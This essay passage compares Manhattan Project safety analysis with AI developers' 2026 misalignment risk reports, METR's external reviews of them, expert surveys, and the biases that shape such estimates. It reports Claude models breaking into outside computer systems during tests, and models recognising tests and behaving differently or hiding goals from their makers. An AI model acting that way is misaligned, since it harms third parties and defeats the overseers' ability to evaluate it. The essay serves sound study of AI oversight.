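Los Alamos also designed the Bravo bomb, with nine more years of experience. Its designers were no less able than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who had assumed something close to the worst when they lacked a measurement for their study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But Bravo's designers assumed that a reaction they had not properly studied hardly mattered, and this error made the bomb two and a half times as powerful as predicted. The same kind of assumption in the atmospheric calculation could have hidden a real danger.

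AI developers cannot easily produce a safety analysis like LA-602, the Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Physics limits how fast nitrogen can burn, but no known law limits how strongly an AI system might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or how well it might hide that goal. Developers therefore have to rely on tests and judgement.

### What AI developers and governments say

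In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, put the chance of annihilation at about 20 per cent. That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly".

Developers' estimates for their current systems are far lower. Only a month after Amodei's remark, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The two judgements are compatible because the report covers the models of a single summer, while Amodei's remark covers everything that may follow. But a developer usually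 decides about one model at a time. If each of twenty successive models carried an independent 1 per cent risk, every decision might look acceptable, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 per cent.

American political leaders have talked more about losing the race. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In an interview that May, he wondered whether a pause that China did not join would leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Compton had used much the same image to argue the opposite. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of September 2026 that President Trump thought reining in AI required only a smart president. They also repeat a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who share the "Better dead than Red" thinking of some Cold Warriors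 might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as great opportunities. Such remarks are poor evidence of what any leader privately believes, but they do show that governments seldom state how much risk they would accept. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government has a limit like the one attributed to Compton.

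Experts disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. The table gives the median answers from both.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power, from any advance in AI | 5% |
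| Other researchers in the same survey | The same outcome, caused by losing control of AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% |

The first two rows show how unreliable these figures are. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total, but researchers asked the narrower question gave a higher number. All the answers also predate today's systems, and none concerns a particular decision to deploy. The spread still matters for such a decision. A government with the 4.8 per cent threshold from the earlier example would deploy if it believed either group in the tournament and hold back if it believed either group in the survey, so it could find respectable support for whichever choice it already preferred.

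### METR's review of Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic claimed in an August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed the claim in some detail and published its findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour.

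METR's main reason for thinking the 2026 models were safe, their limited capability, would not apply to a system that could disarm a nuclear power. The party controlling such a system would have to rely on alignment and safeguards, where METR found the evidence weakest.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The company's public version also omitted some examples that made its monitoring of its models look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

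Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. It is hard to be confident in this conclusion partly because each line of evidence supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself.

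Combining weak evidence is reasonable if the different pieces would fail for different reasons. For example, a sound model might always pass each of four tests, while a misaligned one passes each 30 per cent of the time. Passing all four would lower an initial 50 per cent chance of misalignment to 0.8 per cent if the tests are independent, but only to 23 per cent if a misaligned model that passes one test always passes the rest. A misaligned model could pass several tests by recognising them, and Rendall and colleagues note that current systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

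The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. The gap was unrelated to misalignment, but it shows that a developer can misjudge its own protection for most of a year.

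A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research, which could produce a decisive lead. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's report said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

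The company was not dishonest in describing 1.97 as "less than two," but "roughly two" would have given readers a less reassuring impression of how close the company is.

### How the estimates become biased

People who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to build it. Suppose five researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. Their average is about 16 per cent. If those above 10 per cent refuse to join the project, the average inside it is 2.7 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Departures can have the same effect. Tan mentions the researchers who left OpenAI's safety team in 2024 and said that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. Among rival projects, the most optimistic is the most likely to go ahead, an effect known as the unilateralist's curse.

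Amodei's 25 per cent shows that this selection is incomplete. Some people join or found AI companies because they are worried and want to influence the result. Their presence makes a developer's staff less complacent, but creates a different problem, because these people have to believe that their own work makes things better.

Rivalry can also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. In several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation and that the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes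 the incidents to poor security but also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A company lobbying over regulation has an obvious reason to emphasise the misconfiguration, which explains how the models reached the internet but not why they broke into other people's systems.

Commercial pressure can lead developers to overstate danger as well as understate it. A company may gain from calling its product dangerous, because that makes it sound powerful and because strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. Developers' statements could therefore be wrong in either direction, and their commitments are a safer guide. Mowshowitz lists, among recent criticisms of Anthropic, a change to its safety policy that dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.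 Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise to stop alone puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race, so the race models would predict this change even if the developer's beliefs about the danger stayed the same.

Beliefs about the rival can be biased too. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for instance, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to take actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Ó hÉigeartaigh may be overstating his case, because China's intentions are partly secret. But a party that exaggerates its rival's determination will find its own risks more acceptable,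 even if it estimates those risks accurately.

Trust in one's own caution is probably the hardest bias to correct. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier can show others how to build AI responsibly and has more influence than it would further back. After a White House agreement on AI, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Amodei accepts the company could have handled better. The analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would leave time for safety work. He may be right that a leader can take more care, but it must choose to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

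Every serious competitor can believe it is the safer party, and that belief can make deploying first look like a duty. Developers see their own precautions in detail and their rivals' only from outside. Their own record may be less impressive than they think. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses discussed in the August 2026 report, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

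Rivals may also be more cautious than they appear. In his memoirs, Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Speer is not a very reliable witness, but if he was right, the leader the Americans feared most had at least considered the danger that worried Compton.

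### Those in control know most and would suffer too

A biased insider's estimate of safety may still be better than an ignorant outsider's. The people who build a technology usually understand it best, and a shared catastrophe would kill them and their families along with everyone else. Bethe could settle whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because he knew nuclear physics as well as anyone alive. An outsider in 1945 could have done little to answer that question. METR also depended on insiders, since it based its October review entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote.

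In a national project, the scientists would understand the system, but a president or party leader would decide whether to use it. The scientists' estimate of the risk would pass through several layers of officials, each with a reason to simplify it, so a physicist's "very unlikely, if our assumptions hold" can easily reach the leader as "safe".

Inside knowledge also helps less when the system may be deceiving its makers. A capable AI system might behave differently because it is being studied, which the nitrogen in Bethe's calculations could not do, so its developers could have more data than anyone else and still be wrong about its safety.

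A controlling party that would share the harm has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, but only if the estimate could change what it does. A state that is certain its rival will deploy may see no reason to study the danger further, since in Tan's model it would deploy either way. The gains are also less widely shared than the harm. A few leaders and companies would gain extraordinary power or wealth if a system succeeded, but its failure would kill eight billion other people too, who stood to gain nothing comparable. A leader who weighs only his own prospects will accept more risk than those people would want him to.

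The harm from losing control of a superintelligence is also more abstract than nuclear retaliation. Kennedy's advisers could estimate how many cities surviving Soviet missiles would destroy, and they had seen photographs of Hiroshima. No superintelligence has ever escaped control, so two leaders who think it equally likely may fear it very differently.

### What outside reviewers can and cannot check

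A second opinion is valuable if it is independent. Suppose a developer and an outside reviewer each wrongly approve one dangerous system in five. If both must approve and their errors are independent, only one dangerous system in twenty-five is approved. If the reviewer sees only what the developer chooses to provide, the rate stays closer to one in five.

Los Alamos provides an example of the weaker kind. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that shortly before the first test, a physicist asked him to check the arithmetic in a calculation of the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but objected that nobody could have measured the reaction rates it used. The physicist replied that he had only wanted the arithmetic checked.

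Reviewers of AI now see more than Hamming did, though their access varies. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it removed nothing. METR saw extensive private data for a later study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The same evidence might therefore both reassure the public and speed up a rival, and this conflict would be much sharper between governments.

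Review has already found problems that developers missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic was expected to revise the public version.

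In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would do this whatever others did. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the people it is checking, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

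The point about authority seems the strongest. METR can only publish, without the state power that a bank supervisor has. Publishing may be enough to influence a company that depends on its reputation, but this has not faced a hard test, because METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk is low. That test would come if a reviewer judged a valuable system too dangerous to use while a competitor was about to release its own.

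A government would be even harder to check than a company. It can regulate a company, but if it controls the technology itself, nobody in the country may have the power to overrule it. It would probably classify the project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project in 1942, and choose reviewers it trusted. A rival state would have the strongest motive to look for faults, but also good reason to exaggerate them. Scientists from allied countries might be better reviewers, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they would gain less from a victory. However, they could stop a deployment only if the leading state had given them a veto in advance.
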